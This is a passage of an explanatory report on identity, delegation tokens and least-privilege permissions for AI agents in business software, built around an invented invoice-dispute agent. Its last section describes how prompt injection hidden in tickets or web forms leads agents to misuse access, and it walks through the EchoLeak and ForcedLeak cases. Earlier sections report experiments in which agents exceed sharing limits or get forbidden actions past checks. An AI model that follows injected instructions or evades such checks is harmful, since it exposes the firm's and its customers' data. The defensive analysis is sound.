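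If the invoice agent has its own account, it appears by name in the log, and an administrator can disable it without affecting anyone else. South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes an improved version of the service account as the most likely arrangement for companies in the near term. The identity would include the agent's model, supplier and version. SPIFFE, an existing framework for identifying programs, can give the agent a short-lived credential that renews automatically, so there is no permanent key to steal.

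Even if an agent has its own account, the person behind a request can stay hidden. Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to see customers' bank details asks the invoice agent for them. The CRM receives a request from an agent with permission and returns the details. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. In guidance from May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn about a related case, in which an over-privileged agent acting under a trusted identity leaves logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection" (quoted by Zuplo).

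A separate account is the natural choice for an agent that a ticket starts, because no employee is making a request. When an employee does make one, the platform should receive the identities of both the employee and the agent.

### A token that names the clerk and the agent

South distinguishes impersonation, where the agent looks exactly like the user, from delegation, where a principal lets an agent use some of the principal's authority and the agent stays visible. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program into another without handing over a password, can express delegation through an extension called token exchange. If a clerk starts the agent on the disputed invoice, the exchange works like this:

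1. The clerk logs in through the firm's identity provider, the service that checks employees' logins, and asks the agent to handle the ticket. The agent's application receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a separate credential and obtains a token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the firm's authorization server, which issues access tokens, and asks for access to the finance system. The clerk's token is the "subject token" and the agent's is the "actor token".
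4. The server checks both tokens and the firm's rules on whether this agent may act for this clerk. If everything is in order, it issues a new token for the finance system.
5. The agent sends its request for a $1,200 credit with the new token. The finance system checks the token, issues the credit and records both names.

The new token is a short signed message. Its main fields might contain the following:

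| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The billing clerk | Whose authority the agent is using |
| act (actor) | The invoice agent | Who is making the request |
| aud (audience) | The finance system | Which platform should accept the token |
| scope | Issue credits | Which operations the token permits |
| exp (expiry) | 10:40 | When the token stops working |

The server signs the token, so the agent can't replace the clerk's name with the finance director's without invalidating the signature. How narrowly to limit the permitted operations is a separate decision.

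This arrangement can fail unnoticed in two ways. First, the standard makes the actor token optional, so a server that receives only the clerk's token may issue a new one that names only the clerk, which is impersonation again. Second, the token may name both the clerk and the agent, but the finance system may read only the subject field and attribute the credit to the clerk. A supplier's assurance that its product "supports token exchange" is therefore not enough. The deployer should run a test credit and check that both names appear in the platform's own log.

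Someone who steals the token can also use it until it expires, unless the firm ties it to the agent. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the agent signs each request with a secret key it holds, so a thief who has only the token can't make a valid request. In September 2026, NIST (2026) also published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

Token exchange doesn't work when a ticket starts the agent at night, because no clerk has logged in to supply a token. The firm could store a long-lasting token from the employee who set up the trigger, but the finance system would then attribute hundreds of credits to that employee, who didn't issue them. It is more accurate to let the agent act under its own account and name its owner in the inventory.

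An agent may also act for several principals in one task, according to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*. If three clerks with different permissions give instructions to one agent in a shared chat channel, it's unclear whose authority applies, and South found no widely used protocol for this. The safest workaround is to obtain a separate token for each clerk's request, but that fails if the agent combines their requests into a single action.

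### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the invoice agent asks a contract agent to find the number of licences. The simplest way is for the invoice agent to pass along its own token. The CRM would then treat the contract agent's requests as coming from the invoice agent. If the token also allows issuing credits, the contract agent could issue them, even though it only needs to read the contract.

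Instead, the contract agent can obtain a new token through another exchange. The new token's subject is still the clerk, but its actor is now the contract agent, and a second actor field nested inside the first names the invoice agent. The token lets the contract agent read contracts and nothing else. South calls this narrowing at each step "scope attenuation". An investigator can start with the subject and then read the actors from the innermost outward to see that the clerk asked the invoice agent, which asked the contract agent.

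The nested names are useful as a record of earlier actors, but under the token exchange standard, platforms are supposed to ignore those actors when deciding whether to allow a request. A firm that wants to block a particular chain of agents must therefore do so at the authorization server when the agent asks for the token.

Every exchange takes time because the agent must contact the server. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to a token itself and pass it on. This is quicker, and the receiving agent can't remove the restrictions. But a firm that cancels the first agent's access has no immediate way to cancel tokens that other agents have already derived from that agent's token. South describes revocation as largely unsolved in such systems and suggests limiting how many times a token can be used. If the contract agent's token works for only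 three requests, the agent can make no more than three with it, even if the firm is late to revoke it.

### Crossing into another company's platform

The firm rents its CRM from another company, but it can control who logs in because the CRM accepts logins from the firm's identity provider. A draft standard called Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on this. The identity provider signs a statement identifying the clerk, and the agent sends this statement to the CRM's authorization server, which issues a token for the CRM. The clerk doesn't need to approve a separate connection for every pair of applications, and the firm's administrators can see and control the connections in one place.

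It is much harder to send the agent into the customer's purchasing system to check how many licences the customer ordered. The customer has its own identity provider and no reason to trust the firm's. A SPIFFE credential doesn't help much, because it depends on information about the computers the agent runs on, and the customer can't inspect them. The two companies would have to agree on which identities to accept and how quickly to tell each other about a compromised agent.

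South's paper concludes that existing methods work well for agents inside one organisation but leave large gaps when agents work across organisations. For now, the firm's agent could email the customer and ask. This is slower, but the customer wouldn't have to give an outside agent any access.

### What MCP covers

The first design of MCP had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST confirmed in February 2026 that MCP uses OAuth as its main authorization method. OAuth 2.1 was still a draft at that point.

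This gives an agent a standard way to log in to an MCP server, but South identified two weaknesses in October 2025. First, MCP had relied on dynamic registration, which lets any application register itself with a server and receive an identifier that isn't tied to a real developer or company. Under a proposed alternative, the server fetches a description that the application publishes at a web address, which at least connects the application to whoever controls the address. Second, even with that change, the identifier may show only which application connected, and hundreds of employees might use that application.

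The other weakness matters more for the disputed invoice. MCP's rules cover the connection between the agent and the MCP server, but the server must then log in to the finance system. South found that developers often built this second connection in their own way. If the server uses one service account for everybody, the finance system records that account, no matter how carefully the agent identified itself to the server. The deployer has to trace the request all the way to the platform to find out which of the four arrangements it has.

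Several internet drafts address parts of this problem. A draft is a proposal that anyone can submit, and it may change or lapse before it becomes a standard. NIST's August post mentions WIMSE, which covers the identity of programs that work across several systems, and Transaction Tokens, which carry the original authority through a series of services and allow it to be narrowed along the way. Another proposal would let companies create and delete agents' identities on many platforms with SCIM, the standard they already use for employees' accounts.

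Support for any of these drafts is a sign of a supplier's direction, but two products that support different versions of a draft may not work together. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said its main concern was the gap between what people expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

### NIST's questions and the replies

The US government has started to work on guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposes a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper consists largely of questions, and the NCCoE took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The questions include which details an agent's identity must contain, how to issue and revoke an agent's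 keys, how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and how to link its actions to a person's authorization. One of the harder questions is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

Another question in the paper is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A firm probably needs both. The invoice agent needs a lasting identity to have an owner and a history. Each run should also have its own number and short-lived credentials, so that an investigator can tell Tuesday's run from Wednesday's.

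The project focuses on agents inside an enterprise and leaves out, for now, agents from untrusted outside sources. This makes quick results more likely but postpones dealing with the customer's purchasing system.

NIST received more than 600 responses, according to the announcement of a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It drew on them for its August post and then for the ten design principles it published in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it serves, and an investigator should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST concedes that current standards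 and products don't fully meet all ten principles.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.) In mid-November 2026, the project was still collecting comments and had not yet published a draft project description. It will eventually produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Until the guide appears, a supplier can say that its product follows NIST's principles, but there is no finished NIST design to compare it with.

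### Sponsors, and what happens when they leave

Identity vendors have released products for this without waiting for the guide. Microsoft offers Entra Agent ID, which extends its directory of employees' logins to agents, and Okta has a similar product. South describes such products as a way to discover, approve and audit agents through procedures like those for people, but warns that different vendors' systems don't work together well.

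Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity in the directory and requires a human sponsor, who is responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the firm still needs it. Someone else can manage the technical side. This requirement prevents an administrator from creating an identity that nobody is responsible for, but it can't ensure that the sponsor knows what the agent does. If one IT administrator sponsors all ten of the firm's agents just to complete the form, nobody who understands billing is responsible for the credits. The requirement also doesn't cover agents that were never added to the directory, such as the one in the clerk's browser.

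The sponsor's name is most useful when that person leaves the company. What happens to the agent then depends on how it logs in. If it uses the departing clerk's login, it stops when the firm closes the clerk's account, perhaps halfway through a task. A manager who depends on the agent may ask IT to keep the account open, but then the former employee will still appear to be issuing credits. If it uses a shared service account, the account keeps working, and the former employee may still know its key.

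An agent with its own account also keeps working after the firm closes the clerk's account, but with nobody responsible for it. If the agent needs a token that names the clerk, the authorization server should stop issuing those tokens once the clerk's account is closed. Tokens already issued may last a few more minutes, and the agent can still serve other clerks.

South advises against tying an agent's management to one employee and recommends automating the transfer of ownership. The firm could connect its inventory to the personnel system, so that when an employee resigns, it gets a list of the agents that employee owns. The head of billing then has, say, two weeks to name a new owner for each. Any agent without a new owner by then loses its access, and the firm changes any key the departing employee could have copied.

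Revoking the tokens of an agent the firm no longer wants leaves its registration and permissions in place, so someone could issue it new tokens. South recommends deleting the identity in the central directory and sending the deletion to every connected platform, where administrators should also remove the agent from access lists and transfer or delete anything it owned. The firm should keep the inventory entry, mark it as retired, and not give a later agent the same name. Otherwise an auditor who finds "invoice agent" beside a credit from last spring might question the wrong agent's owner.

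## Deciding what each agent may read and change

Once a platform can recognise the invoice agent, an administrator has to decide what the agent may do there. Under the decades-old rule of least privilege, an account gets only the access its task needs. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because nobody knows in advance exactly which records the agent will open.

### Roles, records and scopes

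Platforms usually combine roles with narrower limits. Record rules restrict which contracts a billing clerk may read, such as only those of customers in one region. Field rules hide part of a record, such as the customer's bank details. The scope of an outside program's access token also limits what the program can do.

The billing clerk's role is usually too wide for the invoice agent, although assigning it is the quickest way to set the agent up. Suppose the role covers 8,000 contracts and credits of up to $5,000. The firm made it that wide because clerks cover for each other and any contract might come up. No clerk reads all 8,000, because that would take months and snooping could get the clerk fired. The firm was relying partly on this restraint, although nobody wrote it into the role. An agent doesn't risk being fired, and at 1,400 calls a day it could open every contract in six days.

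*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the same point about a "support assistant" role. The assistant's permissions ought to vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data, but a role grants the same permissions on every ticket. Token scopes are also too coarse. A scope for sending email doesn't specify who may receive the email or when the task is over. A token that lets the invoice agent "issue credits" covers a credit of $120 and one of $120,000. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can add the details of a single transaction, but the platform must be able to enforce them.

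The tools that connect an agent to a platform can widen its access further. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a Salesforce tool that can retrieve any record when the agent needs only sales opportunities. It also warns that permissions accumulate, because new features of an MCP server request more access and nobody revokes that access when those features disappear.

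### How much access goes unused

Most of the evidence on excess access concerns accounts and programs in general, but it is relevant to agents because an agent that inherits an account also gets its unneeded permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) collects several earlier findings. In one vendor's analysis of cloud services, accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Another study found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are mostly ordinary automation.

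Researchers gave 11 language models a choice of tools in 544 scenarios, and six of them picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also cites a benchmark that found substantial over-privilege among ten leading models. An agent may therefore use excess access even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

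*SkillScope* (2026) examined published "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to their agents. Judging by its category breakdown, it confirmed excess privileges in about 6,600 of them. Most of the excess came from the plain-language instructions, so an administrator who reviews only the code would miss much of it.

None of these figures shows how much access a typical agent in billing or customer service leaves unused. A firm can measure this for its own agents by comparing their permissions with their logs. If the invoice agent can read 8,000 contracts and opened 240 last quarter, it used 3 per cent of that access. It may still need some of the other 97 per cent, since next quarter's disputes will come from different customers. But if the agent has never used its permission to delete contracts, that permission is easy to remove.

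### The overlap within one platform

Within one platform, an agent should be able to do only what both it and its principal are allowed to do. Suppose the clerk may read all contracts and issue credits of up to $5,000, while the firm allows the agent to read only licence contracts and issue credits of up to $1,200. When the agent works for the clerk, its own narrower limits apply. When it works for a trainee who may not issue credits, it can't issue any.

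Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to add this rule to a platform's existing permissions without rewriting them. Their system stores permissions as a network of relations, such as "this clerk may view this folder" and "this clerk has delegated to this agent". An agent may open a record only if all of the following hold:

- A person who may open the record has delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents.
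- The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the record belongs to.
- The record lies within what the person delegated.

If an employee delegates access to an agent for one hour, the agent loses that access when the hour ends and the employee keeps it. Ibrahim and Li prove that every request their system allows can be traced to a person with the right to make it. This guarantee protects the firm only if the agent cannot bypass the system's check.

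When a ticket starts the agent and the agent acts for the firm itself, someone such as the head of billing has to define what the firm delegates to it. Otherwise, only the agent's own access rights limit what it can do.

An MCP server can also break the overlap rule. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites research which found that servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later requests, regardless of who makes them. If the trainee uses the agent shortly after the manager, the trainee's request might go through with the manager's rights. A deployer can test for this by sending a request as the manager and then one as the trainee.

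### The sum across platforms

An agent that works across several platforms can combine the permissions it has on each. The invoice agent may read contracts in the CRM and send replies in the ticketing platform. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send one customer's prices to another. The CRM's administrator never permitted that, and the ticketing platform cannot detect that the text of a reply came from a confidential contract. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

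Other agents can extend this reach. If the invoice agent can't pay suppliers but can edit a CRM field that a payment agent relies on, it could still influence payments. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping such influence. The map considers pairs of agents whose combined permissions span sufficiently distant or sensitive parts of the firm, and the firm chooses how large that span must be. An arrow runs from one agent to the other if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The paper is theoretical, and the map shows possible rather than observed influence. The map is most useful for finding pairs of agents that nobody has reviewed together.

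A firm can also forbid certain combinations of access and abilities. Parkinson and colleagues use a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, under which a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change records or communicate externally. The restriction lasts for the whole session, because an agent that has read a confidential contract still has the contract's contents after losing access to the CRM.

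The invoice agent breaks this guideline because it reads messages written by customers, opens confidential contracts and issues credits. Text hidden in a ticket could misdirect it while it is able to do all three. Under the strict rule, a person or an ordinary program with fixed checks would have to take the final step. A firm might reasonably make an exception for small credits to the customer's own account, because they can do only limited damage. Letting the same agent email contracts to any address would be much riskier.

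### Why approving each step isn't enough

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can break a rule through a series of permitted steps. An agent running on the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar task that limited how much information it could share in total. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose barely helped, with violations in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 legitimate runs.

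The task was artificial, and a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends on the model. But the experiment gives a good reason to limit an agent's totals as well as its single actions.

Some violations can't be detected from a single run, even by a guard that records everything in it. Suppose the firm's agent may settle a dispute with either a refund or a credit on the next invoice, but its choice must not depend on a salesperson's private notes about which customers might leave. Two customers have the same contract and complaint, but a salesperson has noted that one of them might leave. The agent gives that customer a refund and the other a credit. Either choice is permitted, so only a comparison of the two runs shows that the note may have affected the decision.

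The underlying rule, as defined by Pandey and colleagues, is that two runs with the same request and the same permitted information must produce the same relevant output. Because the rule applies to pairs of runs, no single run can break it. A guard that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs in a pair that breaks the rule.

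Nine language models judged such runs step by step, and eight of them approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, about as often as it did in harmless runs. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight found the violation every time and the other found it in 17 of 30 trials.

This result doesn't show that agents often misuse information in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 runs designed to provoke it. But if a field rule hides the salesperson's note from the agent, the note can't affect the agent's choice, and nobody has to detect misuse. Read access therefore deserves as much care as the power to change records.

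### A permission table for the disputed invoice

The firm could give the invoice agent these permissions, all of which end on 31 March 2027 unless the owner renews them:

| Platform | Read | Draft | Change | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketing | The ticket it is handling | A reply to that customer | Send the reply and update the ticket's status | Nothing |
| CRM | That customer's licence contracts and amendments | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
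| Finance | That customer's invoices and credits | A credit of any size | Issue credits of up to $1,200 in total per invoice | Nothing |

The table includes amendments because an agent that can't read them might credit a correct invoice. Too little access can cause errors as well.

The agent may draft a credit of $12,000, but someone else has to issue it. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes the same separation for payments. Its agent has a credential for reviewing invoices and proposing payments, but the payment system does not accept that credential as authorization to pay. A second, single-use credential authorizes one exact payment.

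The limit applies to each invoice rather than each credit because an agent could otherwise issue ten credits of $1,200 on one invoice, by mistake or because something misled it. Even with this limit, an agent that handled 300 disputes in a day and wrongly credited $1,200 on each would give away $360,000.

The firm therefore needs an overall limit too. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. It also covers requests that arrive at the same time. Suppose the invoice agent has $1,000 left for the day and two copies of it each try to issue an $800 credit. If both read the balance before either credit goes through, both credits pass. The system must reserve the money for one request before it considers the next. *Provable Authority* and *Provable Compliance* describe designs built around ChainIT's products, so their examples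 illustrate the controls but don't show how well they work.

A token can still be valid after the reason for using it has gone. Suppose the agent prepares the credit at 10:31 with a token that lasts until 10:40, but at 10:32 a clerk finds the amendment and closes the dispute, so the credit is no longer justified. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a payment passes its first screening and the authority for it is then withdrawn. The bank checks again just before paying and holds the payment. The finance system could likewise check that the dispute is still open before it issues the credit.

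### Where to enforce the limit

The $1,200 limit can easily go unenforced, even when it is written in a table. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. All three control which tools an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call by default. An agent with a tool for issuing credits could therefore enter $12,000, and the framework would pass it on.

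Writing the limit into the agent's instructions isn't enough, because the agent may ignore or misunderstand it. Surapani and colleagues list six places where a firm can check requests, from a guard next to the language model to the platform itself. A guard near the model has more information about the task, but the agent may bypass it. The platform can block a request however it arrives, but often can't identify the task behind it.

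The finance system is the best place to enforce the invoice agent's $1,200 limit because it already has the amount and the invoice number. If the system has no such setting, the firm can put a gateway in front of it that rejects larger credits. The agent must then have no login of its own to the finance system. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning agent deployments, uses both layers in its banking example and gives the agent no credential that bypasses them.

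### When one agent serves both the clerk and the manager

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, if a clerk creates a $12,000 credit that a manager has to approve, the finance system enforces the rule by refusing the clerk's approval.

Now the clerk and the manager both use the invoice agent. The agent misses the contract's amendment and creates the credit on the clerk's behalf. Later, the manager tells it to approve any credits that look correct. It reads the contract again, makes the same mistake and approves the credit it created. The overlap rule doesn't prevent this if the agent is permitted to do both steps, because the clerk may create credits and the manager may approve them. The finance system records the clerk as creating the credit and the manager as approving it, although the agent made both judgments.

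The permission table avoids the problem by giving the agent no right to approve anything. That should include requests for access because, as Parisel points out, an agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

A firm that wants agents to help with approvals could have one agent create credits and another check them, so that neither account can complete the transaction alone. But two agents with the same model and similar instructions may well misread the contract in the same way. One agent might also get around the separation by passing its request to the other. The checking agent should at least read the contract itself instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

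A check in the finance platform is stronger. The platform would compare the agents as well as the people, and refuse approval if either matches. To do this, it must record both names from the token. The check must also apply to API requests, since an agent may never open the approval screen. For this reason, *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing documents that agents read, uses its API to enforce its ban on approving one's own work.

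The firm could also have the authorization server refuse any request for a token to approve credits if the invoice agent appears anywhere in the delegation chain. This would prevent the invoice agent from asking another agent to approve a credit for it. However, unless the request identifies the credit, the server can't check who created the credit and has to bar the invoice agent from all approvals. The rule also misses influence outside the chain, such as a misleading note that the invoice agent left in the CRM.

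The platform check should come first among these remedies because it applies to the transaction itself. It works best with separate agents, because with only one agent it would block every approval the manager delegates.

### An experiment on separating the steps

The checker can also be an ordinary program. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design in which a planner proposes an action, a gate with fixed rules decides on it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log. The test used operating-system commands, including 117 working attempts to get a forbidden action past the checks:

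| Arrangement | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Simple rules on the text of the command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

Much of the improvement came from the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer that limits what a program can change, rather than from the division of roles. The closest equivalent in business software is probably the platform's own permissions, which apply even when an earlier check fails.

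The full arrangement also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1 per cent). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed changes in fewer places. Two controls with different boundaries can therefore block useful work unintentionally.

Jing also tested three language models that were told to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous, with no other controls in place. About 95 per cent of the attempts to get past this instruction succeeded. That figure is too high for a firm where a person answers the requests, because Jing counted every request for approval as granted, assuming the agent might approve it itself. The paper is by a single independent researcher and hasn't completed peer review. Its percentages don't apply to finance systems, but its comparison of the layers is informative.

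### Fixed roles, task grants and checks on each call

The permission table lets the agent read only "that customer's" contracts, which an ordinary fixed role can't express because the customer changes with each ticket. There are broadly three ways to set an agent's permissions:

| Approach | When the firm decides | What the invoice agent gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | When it sets up the agent | All licence contracts and small credits on any invoice | Too wide for any one ticket |
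| Task-by-task grant | When a ticket arrives | One customer's contracts and one credit | The agent may need something unforeseen |
| Policy at each call | Each time the agent sends a request | Whatever the rules allow for that record and amount | Someone must write good rules |

Fixed roles are the easiest to understand and review. But according to *PRISM* (2026), most systems authorise an agent once per session and give it every tool on the connected servers, which is more access than a well-designed role would allow. A firm can often narrow an employee's role by looking at past use, but a new agent has none. *PRISM* proposes deriving the agent's roles from records of test tasks, keeping only the privileges that those tasks need.

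Permissions granted separately for each task are narrower. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a separate language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls before the agent reads any outside material. The list limits how often the agent may use each tool and where important values may come from. For example, if a clerk asks the agent to issue a credit, the agent might have to take the invoice number from the clerk's request and the number of licences from the contract in the CRM.

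This works when a clerk starts the task. When a ticket starts it, the request is the customer's message, so a system that derives permissions from the request lets the customer influence them. In that case, the firm should use a fixed permissions template for billing disputes and fill in the customer's account number from the platform's records.

Policies applied at each call can depend on what has happened since the task began. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a 2025 system that lets a language model draft rules about tools and the values in each call. An ordinary program then applies the rules, and any change that would widen the agent's privileges needs approval. The calendar experiment showed that such a policy also has to keep track of earlier calls.

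The agent's owner and an administrator should write the rules, not each employee. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways to control an agent in a study of 113 people without a professional software background. Participants mostly wrote rules telling the agent to ask them each time, which gave weaker protection than the researchers had hoped. Participants had approved most of the overreach that went through.

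The checks add little delay. Ibrahim and Li simulated 13 organisations with permission structures like those of Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 stored relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every case. At that speed, even 30 checks for one credit would take about a fifth of a second, which is short compared with the time a language model needs. A few checks were much slower, and the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents. The test design may explain some of this, because only the version with agents had to process updates during the test. The data were synthetic, and the test did not measure whether agents could still finish their work.

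These approaches work well together. The firm can give the invoice agent a fixed role that sets the most it may read or change, narrow that role to one customer when a ticket arrives, and check the amount and the status of the dispute when the agent issues the credit.

### Whether tight permissions make agents useless

Agents are useful partly because they can handle cases that nobody planned for, and tight permissions can take that ability away. In the ServiceNow researchers' experiment, agents restricted to ready-made tools, many of them narrow, completed far fewer tasks than agents that could call the API freely. Jing's refusal rate of 11 per cent is also high enough to matter. At the invented firm, where agents close 300 tickets a day, that rate would mean about 33 tickets a day going back to employees.

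But limiting an agent's tools is different from limiting its permissions. An agent with no tool for placing orders can't place them, however wide its permissions are. A firm can give the invoice agent a general tool for searching the CRM and still have the CRM return only one customer's contracts. The agent can then search in ways nobody foresaw without seeing records it has no reason to open. In the calendar experiment, the guard with a running total blocked no legitimate runs, so an effective limit need not make an agent much less useful if it targets the actual harm.

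It is harder to set permissions for an agent whose tasks vary widely. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. Summarising the open issues of one project takes two read-only tools. But the next task might be to repair the code, so a permanent read-only limit would be too strict.

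One proposal is "elastic" least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. More powerful permissions use more of it, for example 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. These amounts are multiplied by 1.5 if the agent already has one of three properties that must not occur together, and by 3 if it has two. The system never grants the third.

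The agent can see these prices when it plans its work and may choose a route that uses less of its budget, such as reading one project instead of all of them. Because it has no natural reason to save its budget, a separate system has to enforce the limits. The idea is plausible, but Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested it and leave open whether it would be useful in practice.

A firm that logs refused requests can use a simpler method, which is to review the refusals and adjust the agent's permissions. Suppose the invoice agent starts with the permissions in the table and is refused on 30 of its first 300 tickets. The owner finds that 24 of the 30 involved customers who had signed their contracts through a parent company, whose records the agent couldn't read. Letting the agent read the parent company's licence contracts solves these cases. The other six involve unusual discounts, and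 the owner leaves them to the clerks.

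## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in tickets and records

A permission table limits what the invoice agent can do, but the customer who writes the ticket can still influence how the agent uses its permissions. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in its source material and wrongly follows as an instruction. If the disputed-invoice ticket contained such text, perhaps in a part of the email that a clerk wouldn't see on screen, the agent might issue a credit that the contract doesn't justify. If the agent had wider access, it might also include another customer's prices in its reply. The attacker wouldn't need a login to any of the firm's platforms.

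### Why business platforms are exposed

Outsiders write much of the text on a business platform. Customers send tickets, suppliers send invoices, and anyone on the internet can fill in a sales enquiry form. Ordinary software stores and displays this text without acting on it. But a language model receives the deployer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email as one text. A developer can label the email as untrusted, but the label is only more text for the model to take into account. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an instruction hidden in such text "competes with the legitimate system prompt", which contains the deployer's standing instructions.

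Databases have a similar weakness, which attackers have exploited by typing commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from the other text they read.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. The trainee who asked the invoice agent for bank details was an employee, but in a prompt injection an outsider uses the agent's authority. Giving the agent its own identity doesn't prevent this, because the request that reaches the finance system does come from the invoice agent.

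Injected text can also go unnoticed for a long time. A CRM may save the contents of a web form as a sales lead, where they look like the firm's own data. An agent may first read them weeks later, when an employee asks an ordinary question about that lead.

### Three conditions

An injection can do serious harm if an agent reads outsiders' text, has access to confidential or valuable records, and can send data out or change something. The Agents Rule of Two is meant to keep an agent from meeting all three conditions at once. The software developer Willison (2025) calls a narrower version the "lethal trifecta", in which the third condition is only being able to send data out.

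The damage is usually small if one of the conditions is missing. An agent that reads tickets but can only sort them might put one in the wrong queue. An agent that issues credits without reading anything from outside can still make mistakes, but an outsider can't send it instructions.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data out without an email tool. Displaying a link or a picture can be enough, since fetching it sends a request to another computer. An administrator who checks only the agent's list of tools would miss this route.

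### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security researchers Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot might retrieve and follow during normal use, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot could reach the employee's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Copilot's adherence to the employee's permissions didn't protect this data, because the employee was allowed to read it.

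Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The ratings differ because Microsoft assumed that the damage could extend beyond Copilot and include some altered data, while the US database assumed neither, according to the official record published by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. The security firm Field Effect reported no evidence of real attacks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none.

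ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found, affected companies that used Salesforce's Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public form into CRM records. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. It put customers' contact details, sales plans and internal communications at risk. Salesforce already had a list of trusted web domains, but one had expired and anyone could buy it for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. An attacker who bought it could have received the data there.

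Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and introduced its main fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The company secured the expired domain again and began to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of outside domains that administrators have approved for the agents. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that administrators had to list every domain their agents needed or risk disruption. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a description of the control as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore blocked a route for data to leave, but the agent still read the same forms.

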